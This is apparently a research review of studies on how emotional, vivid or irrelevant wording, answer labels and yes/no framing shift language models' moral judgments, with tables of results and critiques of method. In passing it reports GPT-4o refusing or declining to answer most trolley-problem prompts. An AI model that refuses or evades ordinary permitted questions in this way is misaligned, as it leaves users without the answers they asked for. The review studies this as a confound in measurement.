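The study did not include a neutral feeling. A version such as "Feeling awake, I cut my daughter off from the internet" would show how much any opening phrase changes the rating. Comparing the positive and negative versions partly controls for this, because both contain an added phrase. Their ratings differ by 0.90 points on average in the forum cases, which extra words alone would not explain. But without a neutral version, it is unclear how much of the gap comes from leniency towards happy narrators and how much from harshness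 towards unhappy ones.

A second problem is that GPT-5.1 chose the emotions to suit each case, under instructions to pick a plausible pair that would create a strong moral contrast. This alone cannot have produced the shifts, because each shift compares judgments of the same act. But the chosen emotions probably have larger effects than emotions picked at random. They are also hard to compare with one another, since GPT-5.1 will have assigned remorse to acts that someone might regret and disgust to acts involving something disgusting.

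The rating prompt was close to the side-by-side test because each model saw all three versions together, so losing track of the plain case evidently doesn't explain why the ratings changed. However, the prompt also asked about the added emotions, which practically encourages the models to rate the versions differently. A fair version would list the facts and ask only for verdicts.

Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the same systematic shifts, based on four people who each rated all three versions of 100 situations. On average, these raters found acts 0.20 points more acceptable with a positive emotion and 0.25 points more acceptable with a negative one. The second figure comes almost entirely from one person, since the four changes were -0.26, +0.31, +0.08 and +0.85, and the average without the last is +0.04. Four people are too few to show how people in general respond. Saim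 and Jiang also cite earlier research on the same forum in which models overlooked emotional cues that human raters used, so it is not settled that models give such cues too much weight.

### Suffering that the act would relieve

Vivid description raises a different problem, because its effect depends on whose suffering it describes. Sauter and Schirmer started from dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule, such as "Do not kill" or "Do not break the law". In 138 of these, they added a vivid description of suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, such as the hostages' screams in the earlier example. In other versions, they spelled out the good consequences of breaking the rule, or made the person in need a relative or friend. They tested 22 models on all the versions.

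Nearly every model became more willing to break the rule. Most shifts were between 5 and 15 percentage points, but this range covers all three kinds of change. Vivid suffering alone shifted the models' verdicts by about 4 to 8 points on average, depending on the developer. It made them more lenient towards rule-breaking, the opposite of what we would expect if negative emotion simply made verdicts harsher. Among the rules with enough cases to test, the emotional shift was smallest for killing (4.7 points) and largest for depriving someone of freedom (9 points). A judge who thinks killing needs an especially strong justification would show the same pattern, but safety training could also explain it.

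Leakage of sentiment could also explain the shift, so the shift alone doesn't show that the models were following reasons. In the hostage case, the option that breaks the rule is "I kill the leader", which is also the grimmer of the two sentences. The screams could therefore push a model towards it whether or not the model treats them as a reason to rescue anyone.

Testing an equally vivid description of the leader's death would distinguish the two explanations. A model that follows reasons should become less willing to kill, while leakage would still make it more willing. Sauter and Schirmer cite research that found a similar contrast in humans. Vivid descriptions of the direct harm made people more likely to follow moral rules, while vivid descriptions of the victims' suffering made them more willing to break a rule to relieve it. The experiments on models tested only vivid descriptions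 of the victims' suffering.

The researchers also surveyed 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas. About 57% of the answers to the plain versions favoured breaking the rule, and vivid descriptions of suffering raised this by 10.5 points (interval 4 to 18). People therefore seem to respond at least as strongly as the models do. This does not make the shift reasonable, because the survey measured first reactions rather than verdicts people would defend. Participants were told to go with their "gut feeling", and each saw only one version of any dilemma.

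If models and people respond to the same reasons, they should also shift on the same dilemmas. The evidence that they do is weak. For vivid suffering, the correlation between a model's shifts and the human shifts averaged only 0.13 across the 22 models, and ranged from -0.33 to 0.61. But only about 33 people would have seen each version of a dilemma, so chance alone moves the human shift on a single dilemma by roughly 12 points, which is more than the average effect. Low correlations are therefore likely even if people and models use the same reasons.

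Individual cases provide some clearer evidence that models weigh emotional details poorly. In a dilemma about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT and Claude models switched completely from one answer to the other when Sauter and Schirmer added a mention of "sleepless nights and anxiety". Lost sleep is relevant to such a decision, but it is hard to see why it should settle it. In cases about assisted death, a description of the patient's agony shifted people's judgments but not those of most models. When the emotional detail repeated something people could already assume, such as distress in a life-and-death emergency, their judgments changed little, while models often responded as if it were new information.

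How much a model should respond to emotional wording also depends on its job. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system may need to ignore emotional emphasis to treat identical cases alike, while a personal assistant may need to notice distress. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B away from the emotional versions, the shift in its judgments disappeared, and its scores on tests of general ability fell by about 1 to 3 points. But they did not compare the vivid descriptions with irrelevant emotional wording, so the steering may remove a model's response to good reasons as well as bad ones.

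### Gruesome evidence in court

Courts also face this problem. The psychologist Jessica Salerno calls it "a complicated question of when is emotion informative and when is it biasing" in ASU News' *ASU professor looks at impact of color photos in court trials* (2017). American judges can exclude a gruesome photograph if they think its biasing effect outweighs the information it provides.

Whether gruesome evidence is relevant depends on what the jury has to decide. A photograph of a wound may help show how badly someone was hurt, which matters for the punishment, but it is usually little help in establishing who caused the wound. Van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025) write in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt* that gruesomeness should have no bearing on guilt, because it does not in itself make the crime more serious or change what the prosecution must prove. Tests on models usually specify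 who did what and ask how wrong it was. Gory detail can reasonably matter more to that question than to a decision about guilt.

Van Doorn's team describe a 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues of experiments on gruesome photographs. Guilty verdicts were slightly more common with gruesome photographs than with neutral ones, and the difference was larger when the comparison was with no photographs. Much of the apparent effect of gore may therefore come from having any photograph at all. Similarly, much of a passage's effect on a model may come from the extra text.

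*Gruesome Evidence and Emotion* (Bright and Goodman-Delahunty, 2006) tested the effects of photographs and verbal evidence on mock jurors (people who judge an invented trial). About 41% convicted after seeing gruesome photographs, 38% after neutral photographs and 9% without any. Making the verbal evidence more gruesome changed neither the jurors' emotions nor the conviction rate. Since most tests on language models change only words, the human evidence gives little reason to expect an effect from gory wording alone. It is also weak evidence against such an effect, because the gruesome words did not produce the emotion that might have changed the verdicts.

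Salerno's own experiments, which CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* summarizes, come closest to keeping the information the same. Mock jurors saw photographs of a murder victim in colour or in black and white. Both sets contained the same information relevant to the verdict, but only the colour photographs increased convictions by making jurors more disgusted. Few jurors would defend convicting someone because the photographs were in colour, so this is good evidence of bias. However, the direct comparison between colour and black and white was only marginally significant in the second of the two studies.

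Disgust seems to be the emotion that matters most here. Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine studies that tested whether an emotion explained the link between gruesome evidence and guilty verdicts. Disgust seemed to explain part of it, while fear and general bad feeling did not, and in most tests neither did anger or sadness. This is consistent with the failure of the bitter drink experiment and others like it, because disgust at a photograph of the victim is a response to the case itself.

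But most of the nine studies had fewer than 50 people per condition, and only Salerno's had adequate samples. The researchers also did not assign people to feel more or less disgust at the same evidence. A juror may feel more disgusted because they have already decided that the defendant is guilty, as the elicitation hypothesis predicts.

Emotional evidence has less consistent effects on punishment, even though it is more relevant there. In a victim impact statement, a victim or relative tells the court how a crime affected them. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarizes a review of 36 studies of these statements. They led to harsher sentences in five of seven experiments, but had no significant effect on death penalty recommendations in 17 of 24. These counts don't account for effect size or sample size, so they cannot show whether the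 statements have no effect or a modest one that many experiments missed.

Vivid suffering can also affect judgments in plainly unreasonable ways. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* defines vividness as the immediacy and intensity with which someone's suffering is depicted. Its meta-analysis and new experiments provide evidence that depictions with more emotional impact lead people to think worse of innocent victims. An innocent person's suffering is no reason to think badly of them. A model that copied this reaction would match people's judgments and still be wrong, so agreement with people is not enough to show that a model is responding to reasons.

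### Whether models notice what matters

A model can give emotional wording its proper weight only if it can tell which details of a case matter. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models and members of the public read short moral cases. They listed the morally relevant features, weighted them, explained why they mattered, reached a conclusion and said what further information they would want. Almost 600 other people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of these tasks.

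The first experiment used 12 cases from published research, where authors tend to mention only what matters. Four of the six models identified relevant features better than the public did, and none did worse. For the second experiment, the researchers prepared 12 unpublished cases that mixed relevant features with irrelevant detail. Three models did significantly worse than the public on these cases, and the other three did about as well.

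Kilov and colleagues report the results as a coefficient β for each model, with the public set at zero. It can be converted into the chance that an assessor prefers the model's answer to the human one:

p(model preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^(-β))

For identifying relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a β of 0.14 on the published cases and -0.35 on the new ones, so its chance of being preferred fell from 53% to 41%. DeepSeek V3's fell from 54% to 47%. These differences are moderate, and the models explained the features they listed about as well as people did.

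Some models have trouble separating relevant details from irrelevant ones, which is a reason not to assume that a model's shift reflects a careful reading. However, the comparison was somewhat unfair to the models, because Kilov and colleagues selected the best of several human answers to each case but used the first answer from each model. Professional philosophers did no better than the public on any task, so the assessors may have been choosing answers they found persuasive or well written. All six models are also several generations old.

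In the second experiment, the researchers used new cases with irrelevant details and removed morally loaded language that might suggest a particular answer. The models may have done worse partly because they had been using such language to find the features that matter. If so, emotional words would attract a model's attention even when they described nothing important. The experiment can't establish this, because the cases differed in several ways at once and a new group of people assessed the answers. Putting the loaded words back into the same 12 cases, and changing nothing else, would show how much the models depend on them.

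## The view that the shifts reflect general sensitivity to wording

A model that changes its verdict after an emotional rewording might have changed it just as much after a neutral one. On this view, almost any edit can shift models' answers to many moral questions in either direction, and emotional edits seem special only because researchers chose to test them.

People who hold this view can accept that a disgusting passage shifts verdicts, but they deny that the shift reveals anything about disgust. To test this, we need to know how far verdicts shift when researchers change unemotional details, such as the letters that label the answers.

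### Labels and the order of the options

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated a study in which models chose whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. Each prompt described two outcomes, "Case 1" and "Case 2", and the model replied with one of those labels. With the original prompts, Llama 2 7B gave practically the same results as in the original study. When Oh and Demberg renamed the options "(A)" and "(B)", the model nearly always chose (B) or gave no valid answer, and its apparent moral preferences almost entirely reversed.

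A flaw in the original study helps to explain this. Its scenario generator put the option that favoured pets over humans in Case 1 about three times as often as in Case 2, so a model that tended to choose "Case 1" because of its label would seem to prefer pets. Oh and Demberg generated a balanced set of scenarios and tested four open models on them with 16 versions of the prompt. Some versions swapped the options. Others only changed the marks separating the instruction from the cases, or turned the instruction into a question.

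| Model | Answers changed with "Case 1/2" | Answers changed with "A/B" | Same answer in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47.8% | 57.8% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 19.7% | 41.3% | 0.01% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.1% | 41.6% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 16.4% | 25.4% | 12.6% |

Oh and Demberg's conclusion that the models lack the capability for moral reasoning in these dilemmas is too strong for the largest model. It gave the same answer in all 16 versions 12.6% of the time, while a model choosing at random would do so about three times in 100,000 (2 × 0.5¹⁶). Its consistency therefore reflects some real preferences, mainly for saving more lives and for saving humans over pets. The researchers also compared each new prompt with a single run of the original, at a setting where models pick their words partly at random, so some answers would have changed even if the wording had not.

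The models did much better when the choice was easy. When one option killed the pedestrians and the other spared them, Llama 3.1 70B chose to spare them 99% of the time with the "Case" labels and 94% with the letters. So labels matter most when no answer is clearly right. Many tests of emotional wording use such cases. Saim and Jiang, for example, deliberately selected forum situations that divide opinion.

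### A preference for "no"

A model's judgment can also depend on the word it has to answer with. In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more inclined than people to endorse doing nothing. In a second, preregistered study with 474 people, most models also leaned towards answering "no", but people did not.

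In Nora's case, such a model might say "no" when asked whether it was wrong to keep the money, and "no" again when asked whether it was acceptable. A researcher would think the model lenient after asking only the first question, or harsh after asking only the second. Cheung and colleagues found both biases again with everyday dilemmas from Reddit. They also compared models before and after fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot, and concluded that fine-tuning probably causes both.

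The preference for negative answers also appears outside moral judgments. *Systematic Bias in Large Language Models* describes a similar preference when models judged the sentiment of texts, and it depended on whether they answered in a binary format or on a continuous scale.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Syntactic Framing Fragility*, found even larger reversals by adding the word "not". They gave 23 models 14 dilemmas, each with four differently phrased proposals, and asked each model 30 times whether it agreed with each proposal. They counted agreeing with "they should do it" and disagreeing with "they should not do it" as support for the same action. Small open models supported the action 29% of the time when the proposal said "should" and 80% when it said "should not". Support rose from 25% to 40% among American commercial models and fell from 31% to 27% among Chinese ones.

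Elkins and Chun subtracted the lowest of the four support rates from the highest for each model and dilemma. The difference averaged 0.52. Like an absolute shift, this measure can never be negative, so chance inflates it. But with 30 answers per phrasing, a model that always answered at random would score only about 0.19, so chance doesn't explain most of the 0.52.

Elkins and Chun suggest that models respond to the words "rob the store" and overlook the "not" in front of them. The small models disagreed with 71% of the positive proposals and 80% of the negative ones. A model that overlooks "not" would behave this way, but so would a model that tends to say "disagree" whatever the proposal.

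Disagreeing with a prohibition is also weaker than endorsing the act. Someone can reject "she should not keep the money" because they think she may do as she likes. In a companion paper, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026), human coders read a sample of the replies and confirmed that models' positions changed with the phrasing. But they found that the agree/disagree scoring overstated genuine endorsement by 38%. In 13% of the replies, the reasoning contradicted the decision the model had just given.

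### A two-by-two test

A plain "yes" combines a verdict on the act, a particular word and a place in the list of options. If the answer changes when researchers reverse the question, any of the three may be responsible. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated them with a crossed design, in which both versions of each irrelevant factor appear with both versions of every other.

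The simplest version has two factors, the direction of the question and the order of the printed answers. The table applies it to Nora, with invented figures for the probability that the model's answer condemns her.

| Question | "Yes or no" | "No or yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong to keep the money? ("Yes" condemns her) | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Was it acceptable to keep the money? ("No" condemns her) | 0.80 | 0.70 |

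Subtracting the bottom row from the top gives -0.50 when "yes" comes first and -0.30 when "no" comes first. If only the verdict mattered, both differences would be zero. Their average is the pull of the word, and half the gap between them is the pull of the position:

word pull = ½ × (-0.50 + -0.30) = -0.40

position pull = ½ × (-0.50 - -0.30) = -0.10

A negative word pull means the model favours "no", and a negative position pull means it favours whichever answer comes last. The two pulls add up to -0.50, the figure a researcher would get by reversing the question and always printing "yes" first. The average of all four cells, 0.55, is the best estimate of the model's judgement of Nora, because each pull raises two cells and lowers the other two equally.

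Huang used the method to test ten recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials. Claude Sonnet 4.5, without extended reasoning, had the largest overall bias, at -0.91 on a scale from -1 to 1. The word accounted for -0.70 of this and the position for -0.21.

A model that favours one answer to a yes/no question might favour the word itself, or it might favour affirming or rejecting what the question proposes. To separate these, Huang added a version with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which verdict. With these labels, Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no preference for either verdict (0.04). So the model had favoured the word "no" and the option listed last, and had no particular inclination to reject what the question proposed.

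GPT-5.6-Luna showed the opposite pattern. Its overall yes/no bias was only -0.08, which most researchers would have accepted as unbiased. With neutral labels, however, it had a pull of 0.42 (interval 0.27 to 0.58) towards affirming whatever the question proposed. That would mean calling Nora's act wrong more often when asked if it was wrong than when asked if it was acceptable.

These results change how the "no" bias should be interpreted more than they refute it. Cheung and colleagues were right that the wording of a question can reverse a model's advice. But counting "no" answers is not enough to establish whether a model tends to reject proposals, and Huang found that this tendency differs from model to model. The crossed design also does not test the separate preference for inaction, because it varies the question but not whether the recommended course involves doing something.

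### Why close cases move most

The same pull can have a large effect on one case and none on another. Huang describes this with a curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(-(θ ± m)/s))

Here θ is the model's position on a dilemma, from -1 to 1, where 0 is a tie. The pull of the question format, m, is added in one format and subtracted in the other. The value s measures how gradually the model moves from one verdict to the other as θ changes.

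Suppose m and s are both 0.2. When the model is evenly split (θ = 0), the two formats give probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, so the format determines which answer is more likely. When the model leans strongly to one side (θ = 0.8), the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.95. A researcher could therefore make the same model look fragile or robust by picking different dilemmas.

Emotional and unemotional edits can be compared fairly only on the same cases. If one study adds disgust to contested quarrels, where judgments shift more easily, and another changes the weather in clear-cut ones, disgust will seem to have a larger effect even if both edits would shift judgments equally in the same quarrel.

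Huang found θ without a yes/no question by having the models rate each course of action in 24 ways, varying the scale, the wording and which end was high. Equivalent versions typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21. The models also stated their decisions in their own words, and two other models classified the replies. The two classifiers agreed 99.3% of the time, and their classifications correlated at 0.87 with the ratings for a typical model.

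These results count against the most extreme form of the general-sensitivity view, which holds that a model has no stable verdict to shift. Much of the instability arises when the model must put its verdict into a fixed answer. But Huang kept the story the same throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how stable the verdicts would be if someone added a sentence to the story.

### Rewording quarrels from the forum

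Van Nuenen and Sachdeva did change the stories. They took 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole" and had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, edit them in three ways:

- Surface edits removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant one.
- Point-of-view edits retold the quarrel in the third person, or in the first person without the forum's vocabulary.
- Persuasion cues added a short remark meant to shift the blame, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing".

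The table shows how often each model's verdict differed from its usual verdict on the original post. The last column shows how often three runs on the original post did not all give the same verdict.

| Model | Surface | Persuasion | Point of view | Three runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.3% | 12.1% | 17.2% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.1% | 10.7% | 22.8% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 8.2% | 10.6% | 27.0% | 13.4% |
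| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.6% | 10.0% | 30.2% | 9.8% |
| All | 7.5% | 10.8% | 24.3% | 8.3% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the last column as a noise floor and conclude that the changes from surface edits mostly fall within it. But the column overstates the noise. If each answer has a 2% chance of departing from the usual one, about 6% of sets of three will contain a disagreement, while only 2% of single new answers will differ. Surface edits therefore probably change verdicts a little, and in GPT-4.1 the rate of change is above even the overstated floor. The verdicts moved in both directions about equally, as the general-sensitivity view predicts.

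Retelling the story from another point of view, with no emotional content added, had more than three times the effect of a surface edit. Models more often decided that everyone or no one was at fault. Perspective may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also adapted the instructions to each format, and instructions have a large effect of their own. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva left 100 posts unedited and asked for an explanation before the verdict instead of after it, 22.8% of verdicts changed. Moving the instructions into the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts overall and 39% of GPT-4.1's.

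That last figure is relevant to the Norm Bank results because Shaw and colleagues put their passages in the system prompt and GPT-4.1 was one of their models. But they put the neutral passages there too, so position alone cannot explain why the negative ones had a different effect.

The persuasion cues come closest to emotional framing, especially the cue "They've done this kind of thing before," which casts the narrator as a repeated victim. It was the most effective of the cues meant to shift blame to the other person. But it adds a fact about that person's past that a reasonable judge could consider. It also contains no emotional language, so it is at best a rough guide to how a stated feeling would affect a model's judgment.

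Other cues moved verdicts in directions that their tone would not predict. Models found narrators at fault 4.3 percentage points more often when the narrators reported that other people blamed them, and 1.9 points more often when they said they had done nothing wrong. In one post, a man questioned his anxious girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea. Three of the four models had judged that nobody was at fault, and three switched to blaming him after his closing question became "I don't think I did anything wrong here."

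How often the verdict changed also depended on the original verdict. Across all the edits, 54% of verdicts that no one was at fault changed, compared with 9% of verdicts that the other person was at fault. One would expect this if edits mostly change the verdict in close cases.

### Two questions about a trolley

Models sometimes change their answers because they take a question as a request for advice. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone pulls a lever that diverts it towards one person. An earlier study tested OpenAI's models with the question, "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" GPT-4o answered "yes" less than half the time, which seemed to show that it was reluctant to sacrifice one person for several.

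Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, tried the same prompt and three variations, 100 times each.

| Prompt for GPT-4o | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Original | 14% |
| "No or yes" instead of "yes or no" | 14% |
| Full description of the case | 100% |
| "Is it morally permissible to pull the lever?" | 99% |

On the original prompt, GPT-4o answered "no" 17% of the time. It refused in 21% of its replies and discussed the problem without answering in another 48%. The low rate of "yes" therefore came mostly from replies without a verdict. If emotional wording made a model more cautious, it could distort a count of "yes" answers in the same way.

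An act can be permissible without being what someone should do, so different answers to the two questions are not necessarily an error. But the full description kept the words "Should I", and GPT-4o still answered "yes" every time, so this distinction cannot by itself explain the original result.

Himmelreich also found, by accident, that GPT-4o's answers changed even when the prompt stayed the same. On 5 March 2026, the model answered "yes" to the original prompt 30% of the time. Nine days later, the same version answered "yes" 14% of the time. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, since there were 1,000 replies on the first date and 100 on the second. Himmelreich suspects a change in OpenAI's safety filters. A team that tested a plain case on the first date and a disgusting version on the second could have recorded a 16-point shift that had nothing to do with disgust.

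### What random instability cannot explain

If changes in wording move verdicts in no consistent direction, the net shift will be close to zero. But in at least one test, on Norm Bank, negative passages made all four models much harsher than neutral passages did. A stable net shift like this, beyond what a neutral passage produces, is the best evidence against the general-sensitivity view.

Without the neutral passage, a consistent shift in verdicts would not show that emotion caused it, because unemotional edits can also shift verdicts in a consistent direction. *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs* (Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six families and found that they judged sentences fair more often in the third person and less often in the second. The models also favoured non-binary subjects and disfavoured male ones. If someone rewrote a third-person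 case as a disgusting experience of "yours", the change of pronoun might therefore make the verdict harsher. Shaw and colleagues avoided this problem by writing their neutral passages in the second person too.

The answer format can also make a model appear harsher or more lenient when its view hasn't changed. Suppose a passage leaves the model's view of Nora unchanged but strengthens its preference for answering "no". The model will appear more lenient if asked whether her act was wrong, but harsher if asked whether it was acceptable. A real increase in harshness would show up in the answers to both questions, so a test needs to include both.

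Defenders of the general-sensitivity view can concede that negative text shifts judgments in a consistent direction but still deny, as in the leakage explanation, that the effect is specific to morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (Liga, Yu and Magnini, 2026) provides some support for this weaker claim, with evidence from inside the models.

The researchers wrote pairs of short phrases that differed by a few words, so that one version was better than the other. In some pairs the difference was moral, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. In others it concerned manners, prudence, taste or evidence. They then looked for the attention heads that affected the verdict in 14 open models. Attention heads are the components that carry information from earlier words to later ones. To test a head, they copied its output from one version of a phrase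 into the other and measured how much the answer changed.

In every model, the ten heads selected for their effect on moral verdicts also affected the other kinds of judgment. When the prompt contained the word "morally", these heads accounted for the same share of the effect on moral verdicts as on the other judgments (a ratio of 1.00, interval 0.92 to 1.07). In 400 separate scenarios, removing them reduced the difference between the models' judgments of acceptable and unacceptable conduct by 37% to 39%, compared with 1% to 3% for ten heads chosen at random.

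If emotional text affects verdicts through these heads, it should also affect judgments of rudeness or poor reasoning. That would weaken the idea of a specifically moral bias. The effect would still not be random, because the heads respond to some kinds of content more than others. They mattered less for phrases about how good or bad a thing was than for phrases about conduct. But when the prompt left out "morally", they mattered as much for phrases in which something good or bad happened to a person, with nobody's conduct in question, as for phrases about conduct.

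The disgusting passages in these experiments often describe something bad happening to "you", so they may activate the same heads as the act the model must judge. Liga and colleagues did not test such passages, and their models had at most 14 billion parameters. One could test the idea directly by copying the heads' output from a run with a neutral passage into a run with a disgusting one and checking whether the verdict on Nora becomes milder.

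## Whether larger and reasoning models are less affected

Many of the large shifts in these experiments come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training). People seeking moral advice mostly use much larger models. If emotional wording misleads only small models, the problem should shrink as better ones replace them.

### Stated feelings

Saim and Jiang conclude that models become less susceptible to stated feelings as they become more capable. In the forum cases, positive emotions raised GPT-5.1's acceptability ratings by only 0.12 points out of seven, a tenth of the shift in Qwen-3-8B. But this is a net shift, so larger movements in opposite directions may have cancelled out. The standard deviation of the shifts makes it possible to calculate a typical shift that ignores direction:

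typical shift = √(mean² + standard deviation²)

For GPT-5.1 after a positive emotion, this gives √(0.12² + 0.82²) = 0.83.

| Model | Positive emotion: mean | Positive emotion: typical | Negative emotion: mean | Negative emotion: typical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | 1.81 | -0.52 | 2.35 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | 1.18 | -0.45 | 1.21 |
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | 1.58 | -1.15 | 2.00 |
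| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | 1.58 | +0.15 | 1.76 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | 1.58 | +0.12 | 1.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | -0.12 | 1.10 | -0.17 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | 0.83 | -0.24 | 0.83 |

GPT-5.1 is still the steadiest model, but its typical shift after a positive emotion is about half of Qwen-3-8B's, not a tenth. Gemini-3-Flash's average shifts are close to zero, although its ratings typically moved by more than a point. Random variation also increases the typical shift, so it may account for some of this movement.

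Only two families in the study include both a smaller and a larger model. The larger Llama model was steadier on both measures, though it is also a later version. After positive emotions, the larger Qwen model's judgments shifted as much as the smaller one's, but in a less consistent direction. The Qwen comparison is a doubtful test of size because the larger model uses only about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token.

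The difference between smaller and larger models is clearer for claims about what someone deserves. Negative emotions lowered these ratings by 1.30 points in the smaller Llama model and 0.42 in the larger one, and by 1.09 points in the smaller Qwen model and 0.10 in the larger one. However, anger had a much larger effect on the larger Qwen model than the 0.10-point average across negative emotions.

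GPT-5.1 also wrote the emotional versions that it rated. It may have treated the wording it added as irrelevant to how harshly it should judge the act, which would make its ratings look more stable than they are for other people's writing.

### Irrelevant passages

Shaw and colleagues compared more sizes within each family, using clear-cut cases in which a model chooses between a better and a worse action. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the better action after unrelated neutral and negative texts.

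| Model | Neutral text | Negative text | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 49.5 | 49.8 | +0.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 90.7 | 77.1 | -13.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.8 | 95.5 | -2.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.8 | 87.9 | -10.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 65.5 | 61.6 | -3.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 75.1 | 66.0 | -9.1 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 95.7 | 92.2 | -3.5 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 71.0 | 66.5 | -4.5 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 90.2 | 86.9 | -3.3 |
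| Qwen3 4B | 98.8 | 95.4 | -3.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 99.7 | 98.5 | -1.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.7 | 98.6 | -1.1 |

In the Qwen family, the effect mostly shrinks with size. In the Gemma family, the effect was much larger in the largest model than in the 4B model. The extra text alone can't be the reason, because neutral texts barely changed the largest model's choices. The smallest Gemma model chose the better action about half the time whatever text came first, so it seems unaffected only because it was guessing.

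Negative texts affected Qwen3 32B less than Qwen3 0.6B in percentage points, but more in relative terms. The larger model's chance of choosing the worse action rose from 0.3% to 1.5%, about five times as high, while the smaller model's rose from 29% to 34%, an increase of about a sixth. However, an average as low as Qwen3 32B's can depend on a handful of cases, and the similar rise in GPT-4.1 was not statistically significant.

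When the models judged other people's conduct on Norm Bank, size seemed to make little difference, since harshness increased about as much in GPT-4.1 as in Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-4.1 showed smaller effects only in the choices between two actions, though Shaw and colleagues write that it did so consistently. They did not test the extra model sizes on Norm Bank, so the evidence on harshness towards others comes from four models, and the only large one is GPT-4.1, released in April 2025.

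### Suffering that bears on the choice

Sauter and Schirmer found the opposite trend with vivid descriptions of suffering that breaking a rule would relieve. These descriptions made models with fewer than 10 billion parameters 4.6 percentage points more willing to break the rule, compared with 9.2 points both for models with 10 to 100 billion parameters and for those with more than 100 billion. Closed models, which companies offer only through their own services, moved by 7.7 points, and open models moved by 5.8.

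Indecision does not explain why the larger models' verdicts moved more. With plain wording, only 6.5% of the largest models' verdicts were within 0.1 of an even split, compared with 17% for the small models, so the largest models had fewer verdicts that a small shift could reverse.

Newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic were less sensitive than their predecessors, while newer Llama and DeepSeek models were more sensitive. This comparison combines the results for vivid suffering with those for the study's two other kinds of change. The models also differ in age, size and training, so these correlations do not show what caused the differences in sensitivity.

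The results are easier to reconcile if relevant and irrelevant wording are considered separately. A more capable model should ignore a smelly stranger at a station but may have good reason to give weight to a hostage's suffering. Greater capability could therefore reduce shifts caused by irrelevant wording and increase those caused by relevant wording. This would not explain the results for the 27B Gemma model or GPT-4.1's verdicts on Norm Bank, where large models responded strongly to passages unrelated to the case.

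### Telling the model to ignore it

Telling the models to disregard irrelevant context changed little when Shaw and colleagues tried it on the clear-cut cases. The gap between neutral and negative texts grew from 2.3 to 3.3 points in Gemma 3 4B. It shrank from 9.1 to 7.8 in Llama 3.2 3B, from 3.4 to 3.1 in Qwen3 4B and from 1.1 to 0.8 in GPT-4.1.

Shaw and colleagues take this as a sign that the biases are deeply embedded. A simpler explanation may be that the instruction helps only models that can identify irrelevant details, which Kilov and colleagues found some models do poorly. In Sauter and Schirmer's experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, instructing the model to suppress its response to emotional detail worked less well than steering at full strength. They also found it hard to write an instruction that worked reliably across cases.

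Fine-tuning does not seem to help either. In the base models, which had not been fine-tuned, negative texts reduced how often the model chose the better action by more than neutral texts did. The difference was 1.5 percentage points in Gemma 3 4B, 4.3 in Llama 3.2 3B and 1.5 in Qwen3 4B, and it was larger in the chatbot versions of all three. But the base models chose the better action only 60% to 71% of the time after neutral texts, so they may have been too poor at the task for a fair comparison.

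### What reasoning adds

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, which might help them identify irrelevant passages. Shaw and colleagues tested this with Qwen3 4B, using two randomly chosen texts of each kind per case. Negative texts reduced how often it chose the better action by 4.4 points more than neutral texts did with reasoning on, and by 3.5 points more with it off. Sauter and Schirmer switched reasoning off for their main tests and report only marginal differences when they switched it on.

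Qwen3 4B's written reasoning suggests why the extra steps did not help. After reading about an untidy roommate, the model wrote that "maybe the user is in a bad mood" and used this to predict what the user would do, connecting the passage to the case as a reader of a story would.

Tak and colleagues induced emotions in the models themselves and found that reasoning can make those emotions stronger. This is compatible with the other two results because here the emotion was part of the task. When a prompt tells a model to be afraid, more reasoning gives it more room to work out how a frightened person would choose. Qwen3 4B, for example, calculated that one option was better and then picked the other to stay in character.

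Steering could have a similar result for another reason. The added vector influences the words of the reasoning, and those words become input for the rest of it. An early sentence that expresses fear can make later ones more fearful, which can't happen when a model answers with a single letter. This mechanism is plausible, but the comparison does not prove it.

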